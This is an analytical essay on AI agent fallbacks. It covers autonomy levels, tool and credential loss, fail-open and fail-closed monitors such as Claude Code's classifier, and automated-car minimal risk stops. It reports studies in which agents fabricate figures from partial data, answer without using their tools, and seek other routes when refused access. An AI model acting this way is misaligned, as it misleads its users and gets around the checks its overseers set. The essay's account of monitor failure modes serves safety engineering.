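# When Falling Back to Lower Autonomy Makes an AI Agent Less Safe

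## Autonomy levels, fallback and the argument that less autonomy is safer

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that let it read or change things outside itself. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and run parts of their computer networks. Partway through a task, an agent can lose something it depends on: a tool stops responding, a credential expires, or the program that checks the agent's actions goes down. Developers usually have the agent stop then or pass the unfinished task to a person. They reason that an agent that does less on its own can do less harm.

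That reasoning is often right, but it depends on conditions that do not always hold. An agent can stop after the first of two actions that only make sense together. The person taking over can receive the task too late or know too little about it to finish it. Engineers faced the same problem earlier with driving automation, where a car that cannot continue has to return control to its driver or stop in traffic.

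### Agents, tools, permissions and monitors

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate within an environment and take actions in it. The model at the centre, typically a large language model, produces only text, so the agent affects the world through its tools. Some tools only read information, such as a customer's record, while others write, which means they change something, for example by sending a payment, deleting a file or altering a setting.

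In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent move 1,000 customers from an old billing service to a new one in 20 batches of 50. The agent has separate tools for reading customer records, cancelling old charges and creating new ones. For each batch, it first cancels the customers' recurring charges in the old service, then creates matching charges in the new one. Between these two steps, 50 customers have no charge in either service.

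A permission is the authority a tool call needs to succeed. It is usually a credential, such as a secret key that the billing service checks, or a person's approval. The billing agent needs a credential for each service, and one can expire while the other still works. A monitor is a person or program that checks the agent's actions and can block them or raise an alarm. Here it might be a program that compares each new charge with the old one and blocks the new charge if the amounts differ.

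### What an autonomy level measures

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. In practice, this means how much the agent does between points of human involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. An operator runs the billing migration herself and calls on the agent for single steps. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time. A consultant answers the agent's questions, such as how to treat customers with unusual discounts, and can pause the agent but may not be able to take control directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a credential or approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

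On this definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Autonomy is also separate from the range of an agent's powers. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that has high autonomy because it runs unsupervised in the background all day, even though the only tool it can call is a calculator. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its five levels range from only observing to delegating authority to subordinate agents, and an agent with permission to take part in an action may still need a person's approval before the action goes ahead.

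Other scales combine these things. One in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) runs from systems that can conduct a single automated task to systems that perform all tasks without oversight, so it partly measures the range of tasks a system can handle. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate computer networks and cloud services, defines each level by the tools the agent may read with, the tools it may write with, and the checks it cannot bypass before writing. Its levels range from a copilot that only reads and summarises to a closed-loop controller that keeps making changes and verifying their results.

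"Lowering an agent's autonomy" can therefore mean taking powers away from it or involving a person more often, and people who recommend it tend to mean both. But one can happen without the other. Suppose the billing agent loses its credential for the new service. It now has fewer powers, but no person is more involved. Unless someone has planned for the loss, the agent may keep running alone, able to cancel old charges but not to create new ones.

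### Who performs the fallback

A fallback is what a system does when it can no longer carry on as planned. It may stop, continue with fewer powers, or hand over the unfinished task to a person. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out the numbered levels of self-driving, which depend on both who does the driving and who performs the fallback.

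At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and be ready to take control "with or without warning", in the words of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving under certain conditions and needs no supervision. The person in the seat still performs the fallback after a takeover request, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds to give them time to take over. At Level 4 the system must be able to perform the fallback itself and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable and usually stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In an ISO/SAE example, a driverless car has a failure in a city centre, turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

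The standard treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform one may not be able to perform the other. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself where there is a clear shoulder but not where there is none, and that partial ability does not make it a Level 4 car. Likewise, an AI agent's skill at moving customers between billing services is no evidence that it can repair a half-finished batch. ISO/SAE also note that the designers of a Level 4 vehicle may bar its user from performing the fallback to reduce the risk of a crash. Designers who do this are treating the return of control to a person as a hazard.

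What a fallback must achieve depends on whether the system has a safe off state. A fail-safe system has one and enters it when something breaks. On many trains, for example, air pressure in a pipe along the carriages holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them, and signals keep other trains off the stretch of track where the train has stopped. A fail-operational system must keep some function running after a fault. An aircraft in flight has no safe off state because it needs lift and steering until it lands, so its builders fit duplicate control systems and its crew plans for a diversion to another airport.

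The billing agent can stop safely at some points, like the train, but not at others, like the aircraft. Between batches, every customer has exactly one charge, and the agent could stay off for a week without much harm. Between cancelling a charge and creating the new one, the agent, another program or a person has to do further work.

### The case for lowering autonomy

Much of the case for less autonomy rests on the claim that autonomy makes failures more severe, which Bilal and colleagues state as a design rule. On the lower rungs of their ladder, a mistake mainly results in wasted time, unsupported advice or a misleading explanation, because a person still decides whether to act on the advice. Once the agent can execute changes, the same mistake can lead to an unsafe change, a delayed rollback (a return to the previous configuration) or an action that is hard to audit. Feng and colleagues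 add that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that every autonomous system meets conditions it was not validated for. When monitoring shows that the system is out of control, the paper recommends a graded response. A breach of a hard threshold narrows the permitted actions, a persistent breach brings in a conservative policy, and under sustained high risk a person must authorise each commitment. In the paper's supply-chain example, a learned ordering policy gives way to a base-stock rule, an old and simple method that orders enough to bring stock back up to a target level.

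Bilal and colleagues propose similar stop rules for network agents. An agent should stop when it runs out of its allotted time or tool calls, when required evidence is missing, when a check fails or when its observations keep contradicting one another. It then escalates to a person or rolls the change back.

There are good reasons to think less autonomy is safer. Stopping limits further errors, which may matter more than anything else when the agent's own judgement is at fault. If the billing agent has been copying the wrong amounts, stopping after the first batch leaves 50 wrong charges, instead of 1,000 if it had carried on to the end. A person may also know something the agent does not, such as a pricing change announced that morning. And a needless stop often causes only a delay.

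But the general rule rests more on argument than on measurement. Bilal and colleagues call their rule qualitative and derive it from what each level allows an agent to do. Dai and colleagues describe their article as conceptual. Neither group tests whether an agent that drops a level mid-task does less harm than one that carries on, and neither treats dropping a level as safe in itself. Dai and colleagues insist that fallback be "a designed operating regime, not an improvised human response". Bilal and colleagues give their stopping procedure as pseudocode, which leaves out the parts that are hard for the billing agent. They say that implementers must still define what happens when a tool fails partway, how to retry, and how to compensate for actions already taken.

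Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs one approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none, if the user simply approves. They also acknowledge that a user's intervention can make the result worse, for instance when the information is too complex for the user to follow.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument that an agent in trouble should fall back to lower autonomy needs four premises:

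1. The agent, or whatever system performs the fallback, can carry it out with what remains after the loss.
2. The stopped state is safer than continuing.
3. The stop takes effect.
4. The person who receives control can use it in time.

A plain stop does not need the last of these, provided the stopped state can wait. A handover does.

The billing agent shows how each premise can fail on its own. If the planned fallback is to restore the charges cancelled in the current batch, the agent needs the credential for the old service, and it cannot fall back if that credential has just expired. Stopping is harmless between batches but leaves 50 customers unbilled in the middle of one. A stop command may arrive after the agent has sent its requests to the new service, which then keeps creating charges even though the agent has stopped. Even if the stop works, the engineer on call may not read the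 agent's message until the next morning, after the invoices should have gone out.

If a premise of the argument fails, that removes one reason for thinking that lower autonomy is safer, but continuing may still be worse. For example, if the monitor has found wrong amounts in the new charges, leaving 50 customers unbilled could easily be a smaller problem than billing hundreds incorrectly. Deciding what the agent should do requires comparing the options in its particular situation, because their autonomy levels alone don't determine which is safer.

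### Low autonomy by design and low autonomy by surprise

None of this is an objection to building agents with low autonomy from the start. Suppose a billing agent is moving 1,000 customers to a new service in 20 equal batches and must get approval before each one. Its designer chose where the pauses fall, so every customer has exactly one charge whenever the agent waits for a person. Suppose another agent, built to run the whole migration alone, loses its credential for the new service during the eighth batch, just after cancelling that batch's old charges. It has moved 350 customers, another 600 are still on the old service, and 50 are on neither. Both agents are waiting for a person, and someone glancing at a status page might see no difference between them.

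A collaborator also knows more about the agent's work than an approver does. In Feng and colleagues' account, the collaborator can see the work throughout and has done part of the task herself, while the approver has heard about little besides obstacles. If an agent drops abruptly from the approver level to the collaborator level, its user takes on a collaborator's duties without knowing the work well enough. The driving levels differ in the same way, since a Level 2 driver has been supervising all along and a Level 3 driver may not have been.

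Bilal and colleagues observe that applying network updates in the wrong order can create unsafe intermediate states, even when the final configuration is correct. Similarly, an agent can be safe at both a higher and a lower level of autonomy but dangerous during the move between them. Comparisons of agents that stay at one level throughout a task are therefore weak evidence about agents that change level during it. A read-only copilot does little damage partly because it never begins a change. An agent that loses its write tools halfway through a batch has the same powers as the copilot, but it also has an unfinished change that it can neither complete nor reverse.

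## What an agent can still do after losing a tool, a monitor or a permission

The case for falling back to lower autonomy assumes that the agent can still carry out the fallback, which depends on what it has lost. If it loses a tool, it may be unable to see the system it is working on, unable to change it, or both. If it loses a monitor, it can still do everything it could before, but nothing checks its actions. If it loses a permission, it still has the tool, but the service that the tool calls refuses the request.

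If the billing agent is partway through a batch, with 50 customers on neither service, and can also restore charges it has cancelled, it can repair the batch either by creating the new charges or by restoring the old ones.

| What the agent loses | What it can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading records | Create or restore charges from details it read earlier | Check which customers have a charge |
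| The tool for creating new charges | Read records, restore old charges | Finish the batch |
| The monitor, if the system lets unchecked actions through | Everything | Count on the monitor to catch a wrong amount |
| The monitor, if the system blocks unchecked actions | Read records | Finish the batch, and perhaps restore it |
| The credential for the old service | Finish the batch | Restore old charges |
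| Both credentials | Report what it has done | Finish, restore or check the batch |

### Tools for observing and tools for acting

An agent that loses only a write tool can still check the current state of its work. If the billing agent cannot create charges, it can restore the old ones or send the on-call engineer an accurate list of affected customers. Switching to read-only mode also works, at least until the invoices are due.

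Losing a read tool is often worse than losing a write tool. The agent can still make changes, but it has to rely on what it read earlier and cannot confirm that any change worked. This hinders falling back as much as it hinders carrying on. The agent must know whether the current batch is complete before it can stop between batches, and handing over requires it to describe a state it can no longer see. Switching to a read-only mode doesn't help either, because the agent has lost the ability to read.

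A read tool can also fail without an error message, by returning only part of the data, so the agent has no reason to fall back. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared such failures with more obvious ones. The study gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made selected tool calls fail in one of nine ways. Every task had another legitimate route to the answer. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave the right answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and asserted something false or unsupported in 17.3%.

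The type of fault explained more of the invented answers than the choice of agent did. When a tool returned a plausible fragment of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in an invented result. In one example, an agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. When the operating system refused access to a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in an invented result, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure.

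The researchers then kept the failing call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents invented results in 35.2% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. Telling the agents never to invent a value helped with explicit errors but not with partial data, where they had not noticed that anything was missing. The four models are weaker than today's best, which may do better. But even DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest overall rate of invented results at 5.5%, invented them in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

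Adding a monitor helped as well. A second, stronger model watched for errors, and a program checked the figures in each final answer against what the tools had returned. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But with partial data, invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor mostly stepped in after an error message, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The program's check also misses a total computed from half the rows, because that total matches the rows the agent received.

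This is a reason for designers to make a tool that is working poorly reject requests outright. An agent that gets a clear rejection can usually detect the loss, so it can stop or ask for help.

Most reported tool failures are obvious. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected failure reports from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of 14,829 failures, 10,393 were explicit errors. About nine in ten of the faults the researchers then simulated were permanent, lasting until someone fixed the cause. Bug reports overstate the share of permanent faults, which are easier to reproduce, so the researchers treat this mix as a stress test.

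In one study, agents built on two sizes of one model and three software frameworks faced the same mix of faults. The average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. Most of the agents carried on and delivered worse results. The larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one. In *AgentCE-Bench* (2026), a configurable test of agents, even rejecting one tool call in ten at random noticeably lowered performance.

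Some agents answered from memory instead of using the tool. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, Iannillo and colleagues found a plausible answer that no evidence from a tool supported. One agent did a whole set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. The same problem appeared in 21 of the 450 matching runs without faults, so faults were not the main cause. The person who receives the answer may not realise that the agent never used the tool.

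### When the agent cannot tell whether it has acted

A tool can also complete an action without the agent receiving confirmation. Suppose the billing agent asks the new service to create a charge, the service creates it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the request had never arrived, so it can't tell whether trying again would charge the customer twice or stopping would leave the customer uncharged.

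Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal definition of this problem. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, O(h) what the agent observes after h, and A(h) the set of actions that are safe after h. In slightly simplified notation, the agent faces an ambiguity it cannot resolve when

O(h) = O(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The two histories look the same to the agent, and no single action is safe after both. A better model might guess right more often, but it could not guarantee the right choice because the information it needs never reached it. Even stopping is safe only if the charge went through. If it did not, stopping leaves a customer unbilled.

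The tool's designer can fix this by letting the agent look up whether the charge exists, so that O(h) and O(h′) differ, or by making the request idempotent, so that sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. With an idempotent request, the agent can safely try again without knowing whether the charge exists.

Wang tested such changes with agents running on three models, Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each comparison, Wang changed only the tool's interface and kept the task, model and fault the same. When a response was lost after the action had taken effect, the better interface cut the rate of duplicated actions by 56.9 percentage points over 72 matched pairs of runs (95% confidence interval 37.5 to 76.4). The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models. Wang triggered the fault on purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often responses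 are lost.

Some products already guard against duplicate tool calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally retries when its connection to the underlying model fails. But if the connection breaks after the model has started to issue a tool call, Claude Code does not resend the request. Anthropic explains that resending it could run the same tool calls twice. Instead, Claude Code keeps the calls that arrived complete and continues from their results.

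### Failing open and failing closed

When an agent loses its monitor, its tools and credentials still work. The system then either lets through actions that nobody can check (failing open) or blocks them (failing closed), depending on how someone configured it beforehand.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across a cluster of computers, makes this choice an explicit setting. People and programs change the cluster by sending requests to a central API server. Before accepting a request, the server can send it to a separate program called an admission webhook, which might reject any program that asks for administrator rights. Each webhook has a failure policy for when it times out or returns an error. The server rejects the request under the default policy, "Fail", and accepts it unchecked under "Ignore".

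The main argument for failing closed is security. Kubernetes' *Secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) points out that failing closed stops attackers from getting past a check by disabling it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that might crash its own monitor, by accident or otherwise. If the system fails open, the agent's next action goes unchecked just when something has gone wrong.

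But a system that fails closed also rejects harmless requests for as long as the monitor is down. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends that webhooks that modify requests fail open and that a second check validate the result. Gatekeeper, which enforces policies on Kubernetes clusters, fails open by default. According to its *Failing Closed* page, a later audit should find whatever it missed. That works for a setting that someone can correct the next day, but finding a wrong payment does not recover the money. As a compromise, Kubernetes' 2022 guidance suggests making critical checks fail closed and allowing less important ones to fail open.

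### When blocking everything also blocks the repair

Failing closed can block the change needed to end an outage. Gatekeeper's documentation describes a cluster that loses all its machines, including those that run Gatekeeper. To recover, someone has to add a machine, but the API server can't accept that change without a response from Gatekeeper, which has no machine to run on.

An administrator can still recover by deleting the rule that requires Gatekeeper's approval and then adding a machine. The deletion doesn't need Gatekeeper's approval, because Kubernetes does not send changes to a webhook's own configuration through webhooks. The recovery can still fail if another program automatically puts the rule back.

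A smaller failure can have the same effect. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, part of a Kubernetes course, describes a general pattern drawn from an outage at the software company Jetstack. A webhook stops responding, and its policy is to reject every change it would normally check. Its scope is so broad that this blocks the changes needed for recovery. The course notes that "every link is individually reasonable". Kubernetes also warns that a struggling webhook can delay recovery. When a machine fails, the cluster has to record which programs are unavailable before it can send traffic elsewhere, and if the webhook has to check each of those updates, users wait longer for a working machine.

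Exempting repairs from the check is an incomplete remedy because it is hard to know in advance which actions a repair will need. One example from Gatekeeper is a ConfigMap, an ordinary-looking settings object that some Kubernetes components use to decide which copy of a program is in charge. Exemptions also weaken the monitor, because a faulty agent could cause harm through any action that skips the check.

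The billing agent would need a narrow exemption. Suppose its monitor checks every charge and crashes mid-batch. If the system fails closed, the agent can neither create the new charges nor restore the old ones. Its designer could let the agent take one action unchecked, restoring a charge with exactly the customer, amount and date that the old service had on record. A simple program can enforce that rule without the monitor. Exempting anything the agent describes as a repair would be unwise, because an agent that is copying wrong amounts may mistakenly describe that as a repair.

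### Claude Code's auto mode

In the auto mode of Claude Code, a widely used agent, for example, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on most paid plans use this mode by default from August 2026. Unattended runs, which are started by a script, use it only if someone selects it.

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits in the project folder without review by the classifier. Most other actions, including many shell commands, go to the classifier. When the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code blocks those actions but still allows the ones that don't need review. Anthropic recommends retrying after a few seconds and, if that keeps failing, continuing with read-only tasks.

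What happens after that depends on the problem and on whether anyone is there to answer a prompt.

| Problem | Session with a user present | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is unavailable | The action does not run, and the agent can retry or do other work | The same |
| The classifier blocks 3 actions in a row, or 20 in total | Auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions | The action does not run, and the agent keeps working |
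| The conversation is too long for the classifier to check, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | Claude Code asks the user about that action | The action does not run, and the agent keeps working |
| Anthropic's server, which now runs the check in many sessions, returns no verdict for ten responses in a row | The agent's turn ends with a warning | The run ends with an error |

After repeated blocks, decisions pass to the user if one is present, although Anthropic has found that users accept the great majority of permission prompts. An unattended run has no user to take over. *Permission modes* states that the agent then continues without the blocked action, whereas *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent description, states that the run aborts.

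An agent that continues after a blocked action may finish useful work that does not depend on that action, or it may build on a step that never happened. Aborting the run prevents the second problem but leaves the work at whatever point it had reached. Ending the run only when verdicts stop arriving makes some sense, because a block is a judgement about one action, while ten missing verdicts suggest that the monitor itself is unavailable.

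In Claude Code, a protection against damage can also make damage harder to undo. By default, the classifier blocks several commands that discard recent changes to a project, because they could destroy work the user has not saved to the project's history. Programmers also use these commands to reverse a failed change. The agent can still restore the old text by editing the files, and it may delete jobs it created earlier in the session. If the classifier is down, the agent can keep editing the project but cannot run most of the commands that would test its edits or reverse them in one step, unless the user has approved those commands in advance.

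Losing a permission can also take away an agent's monitor and the use of many of its tools. This happened in Claude Code before version 2.1.216 when a login token expired. Every request to the classifier failed, so auto mode denied every action it was supposed to check until something refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and tries again.

### Losing a permission

A refused permission is usually easier to recognise than a broken tool. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that could not open a file mostly reported the failure honestly. But an agent may not know why it was refused. The credential may have expired, or someone may have revoked it because they no longer trust the agent.

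Revoking an agent's credential prevents further changes but leaves existing ones in place. Undoing an action usually takes the same authority as doing it, because both change the same records. Suppose an agent makes a private folder of customer files public by mistake, and an administrator responds by revoking the agent's access to the storage service. The agent can no longer make the folder private again, so the files stay exposed until someone else does.

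The administrator may still be right to revoke the credential. If an attacker controls the agent, it would be reckless to leave it with access in the hope that it will clean up. But someone else then needs to know that the folder is open and have the authority to close it. A company can prepare for this by giving a separate recovery program its own credential. Some services also let an administrator remove the billing agent's permission to cancel charges while keeping its permission to restore them. This isn't possible if the old service uses a single credential for every kind of change.

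In some of Wang's experiments, the agent's authority or the records it is working on change between planning an action and carrying it out. A weak interface may carry out the action anyway. An interface that rechecked the conditions at the moment of action reduced unsafe actions by 50 percentage points across 72 matched pairs. Wang counted a refusal as correct when the task's rules called for one. This is good evidence that an agent should stop if it loses its authority before acting. But the billing agent in mid-batch has already cancelled 50 charges, so a refusal would prevent a new mistake without helping those customers.

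Kaynar and colleagues observed that some agents look for another route when they are refused access, so revoking one credential may not end the attempt.

### Fallbacks that fail with the thing they replace

A fallback that works perfectly on an ordinary day can still fail when an agent needs it, so the important measure is how often it works after something has already broken. Suppose the billing agent's fallback succeeds in 99% of tests but depends on the company's login service, and failures of that service cause 60% of the agent's tool losses. The fallback cannot work in those cases, so even if it succeeds 99% of the time in the rest, it works in only about 40% of tool losses.

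In *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson, a senior engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a real case. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping website began to show how quickly each product could ship. This information was in a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the website's traffic, so each web server kept copies of recent answers in a cache. If a server's cache failed, it would query the database directly.

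Falling back to the database worked for months, until the caches all failed at about the same time. Every web server then queried the database, which locked up under the load. The entire website went down because the servers were all waiting for the database, and Amazon's fulfilment centres stopped worldwide because they used it too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

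AI agents can create the same kind of load. If a company runs 200 agents and a service begins to fail, they may all retry, check the state of their work and start reversing unfinished changes within the same minute. Each agent's fallback is sensible on its own, but together they could bring down a service that might have recovered.

Monitors can also share components with the agents they check. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If the user's provider does not offer that model, or the user's organisation excludes it, the classifier usually uses the session's own model. The agent and its monitor then depend on the same model. An outage of that model would stop both, which is fairly safe, but a shared blind spot would be worse because the monitor could approve the mistakes the agent tends to make.

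Gabrielson also objects that fallback code rarely runs, so bugs in it can go unnoticed for years. By the time it does run, the engineers who wrote it may have forgotten how it works. Tests are of limited help because the conditions of a real outage are hard to reproduce. For example, a test of one failed cache would not have revealed what happened when all the caches failed together.

Gabrielson would rather make the main path more reliable, or return an error for the calling program to handle. Another option is to deliver what a program needs in advance. AWS sends credentials to its customers' virtual servers ahead of time, and they stay valid for many hours, so programs keep working if the delivery system fails. The billing agent could similarly check before each batch that both its credentials will last until the end. If a fallback is unavoidable, Gabrielson advises using it in production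 as often as possible.

In AWS's newer guidance for AI agents, by contrast, *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends a chain of fallbacks for critical tools, from the main tool to a second one, then to a reduced service and finally to a person. It describes it as a mistake to leave an agent with no fallback path, so that it must return an error or halt. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* extends the idea to the models that agents run on and to groups of agents.

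The two approaches agree about overload. The agent guidance calls for automatic cutoffs that stop an agent from calling a tool after, say, five timeouts in a row, then test every 30 seconds whether the tool has recovered. It also warns that recovery mechanisms that work separately may fail in combination, which is close to what happened to Amazon's caches.

When the main path fails, Gabrielson generally prefers a clean error, while the agent guidance prefers a substitute. The guidance calls for testing fallbacks every quarter, outside production, but Gabrielson wants any essential fallback to run in production all the time. By his reasoning, quarterly trials could easily miss the failures that matter most.

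Part of the disagreement comes from the word "fallback". Gabrielson uses it only for a different way of achieving the same result, so his objections do not apply directly to an agent that stops. If anything, they support stopping, since returning an error is one of his main alternatives. But an error only helps if the caller can act on it. A program can usually retry a web page that failed to load. If the billing agent returns an error mid-batch, the caller may be an engineer who is asleep and can't respond.

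For tools that only read, a fallback chain is reasonable if the second source is independent and the agent is told when service is reduced. The agent guidance requires telling users when quality drops, and Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that the agent needs the same warning. Chains of write tools are riskier. If the new billing service creates a charge but its confirmation is lost, an agent that switches to a second billing tool could charge the customer again. Before switching, the agent needs to find out what the first tool did or be sure that the second will recognise a duplicate.

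The last fallback is a person, and handing over to them may never have been tested. The company could check whether this works by having the on-call engineers restore a small test batch every week, using the accounts and instructions they would have in a real failure.

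## Minimal risk conditions: when a stopped vehicle is still a hazard

A fallback can work as intended and still leave a system in a dangerous place. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument for lower autonomy, which is that the stopped state is safer than continuing. Cars are a good test of that premise because traffic keeps moving around a stopped car, engineers have written standards for how an automated car should stop, and investigators have published details of stops that went wrong.

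### What the standards ask of a car that has to stop

When an automated car cannot continue and nobody takes over the driving, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. This should end in a minimal risk condition, which the ISO/SAE taxonomy of driving levels (also published as SAE J3016) defines as a stable, stopped state.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for the manoeuvre, lists three kinds of trigger. Part of the car or its driving system may fail. The car may be about to leave its operational design domain, the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the system is designed for. At Level 3, the driver may not respond to a takeover request. The manoeuvre is a last resort, and once it starts, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

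Under the ISO standard, the car should stop in the safest way it can, which is not usually the quickest. It should avoid sudden hard braking and keep looking for ways to reduce the risk as it slows down. It may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, for example by stopping in a lane where stopping is illegal.

Two other functions can stop the car. A collision-avoidance system, which runs in parallel with the manoeuvre, reacts to objects the car might hit. A failure mitigation strategy stops the car in its path when a fault leaves the driving system unable to perform the manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of failure mitigation, which it treats as different from reaching a minimal risk condition. But a minimal risk manoeuvre can also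 end in a lane, and the driver behind cannot tell which has happened.

UN Regulation No. 157 sets requirements for the minimal risk manoeuvre in systems comparable to Level 3 that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. According to *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), the car asks the driver to take over and, unless it has a severe failure, waits at least 10 seconds before starting the manoeuvre. It then brakes at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes about 9 seconds and 160 metres. The car normally stops in its current lane, but it may change lanes first if that involves less risk. A separate emergency manoeuvre allows harder braking when a collision is imminent.

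None of these definitions limits how dangerous the final position may be. They specify what the car should attempt, but not whether the best available stop is good enough.

### Why "minimal" does not mean "acceptable"

Let S be the set of stopped positions that a car can still reach, and let r(s) be the risk of position s, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. A perfect minimal risk manoeuvre would end at the position s* with the lowest risk in S. That position is acceptable only if

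r(s*) ≤ τ,

where τ is the highest risk that society or a regulator is willing to accept. Choosing the best position in S does nothing to guarantee this, because every position in S may be above the threshold. If a car's steering fails in a busy tunnel with no shoulder, stopping in lane could be the least risky thing it can do and still be very dangerous.

Brettin and colleagues likewise write that a minimal risk condition is not a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. Karakaya adds that "minimal" does not mean "minimum". The lowest possible risk depends on what other drivers are about to do, which the car cannot determine in advance.

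The two ideas are most likely to differ when the car is badly damaged. The cars that most need a good place to stop often have the fewest to choose from. A fully working car that has to stop because of an approaching snowstorm can choose among many places. A steering fault rules out the shoulder, and a camera fault may leave the car unable to tell whether there is one.

The danger from a stopped car also depends on how long it stays there. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite an earlier proposal to judge whether a minimal risk condition is acceptable by how often cars enter it, how risky the position is, and how readily someone resolves it. As a rough calculation, if the danger stays constant during a stop, a fleet's exposure is the number of stops multiplied by the average length of a stop in minutes and the risk per minute. Ten stops of 2 minutes each would then expose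 people to less danger than one 30-minute stop in the same kind of place. But the danger may not stay constant, and Kröger and Brettin note that even a stop on the shoulder can become unsafe as traffic changes.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

The ISO standard divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The simplest is a straight stop. In an in-lane stop, the car also steers to stay in its lane. Stopping on the shoulder is harder, because the car has to find a free stretch and cross to it, possibly through other traffic.

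Kröger and Brettin compare these positions on fast and slow roads. They add the option of "limping" the car to somewhere off the road, such as a motorway exit or a parking area.

| Where the car stands | Motorway | Urban or rural road |
|---|---|---|
| In a traffic lane | Usually unsafe, so there is a strong reason to move the car | Less dangerous because speeds differ less, but still worth leaving |
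| On the shoulder | Usually the least risky place to stop, though not always an acceptable one | Close enough to acceptable that there is time to arrange help |
| Off the road | Safer once reached, but a possibly faulty car has to drive there | The same, at lower speeds |

Kröger and Brettin call their ordering illustrative and give no measured risks for it. But Karakaya tested part of it in a driving simulator, from the point of view of the people who have to avoid the stopping car.

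The 35 participants first completed a drive with one easy and one critical situation, which gave Karakaya a personal scale for each driver. They then drove on a simulated motorway, where they encountered automated cars with an obstacle ahead. The automated car stopped in its lane, stopped on the shoulder or swerved left. Each participant experienced all three manoeuvres twice, once from behind the automated car and once from the lane beside it.

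From both positions, participants coped best when the car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved, and worst when it stopped in its lane. The swerve represented the car's own driver grabbing the wheel to steer around the obstacle, as many participants had done in Karakaya's earlier experiments.

So a stop in lane was harder for surrounding drivers to handle than an abrupt swerve, which is fairly direct evidence against treating all stops as equivalent. But the study ranks only three manoeuvres in one kind of traffic and does not estimate how many crashes each would cause. It also does not show that swerving is a good fallback. In one of Karakaya's earlier experiments, participants who pulled out to the left had four accidents because they did not notice traffic approaching from behind.

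### The danger of braking

A car also creates a hazard while it is stopping. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, one second (about 14 metres) apart. The first car brakes. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes hard, at 8 m/s², and needs about 33 metres in total to stop.

If the first car brakes at 4 m/s², it travels another 24 metres, so the second driver has 38 metres and stops with 5 metres to spare. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s², as the second does, it travels only 12 metres, so the second driver has 26 metres and hits it. This is why ISO's standard does not require the quickest possible stop.

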